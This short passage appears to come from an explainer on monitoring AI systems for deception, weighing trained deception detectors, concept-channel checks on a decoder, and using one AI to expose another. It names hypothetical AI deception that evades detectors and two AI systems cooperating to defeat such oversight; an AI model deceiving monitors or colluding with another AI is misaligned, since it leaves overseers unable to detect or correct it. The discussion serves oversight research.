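An explainer trained on known cases of deception learns to report what resembles them, so it may miss a kind of deception that nobody thought to include in its training examples.

A narrow channel offers some protection because a person can read the list of concepts and notice if the decoder's answer leaves one out, whereas a raw vector has no such list. This check only works if the encoder includes the concept and the concept's description is accurate.

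Supporters of training one AI to expose another think it could work if researchers design the training well and keep the two from cooperating. Critics say that preventing cooperation is most of the problem. Supporters also say the method only has to work for systems capable enough to help solve the problem for their successors. That is much easier than making it work for arbitrarily capable systems, but critics say nobody has a principled argument for how capable the systems can become before the method fails.
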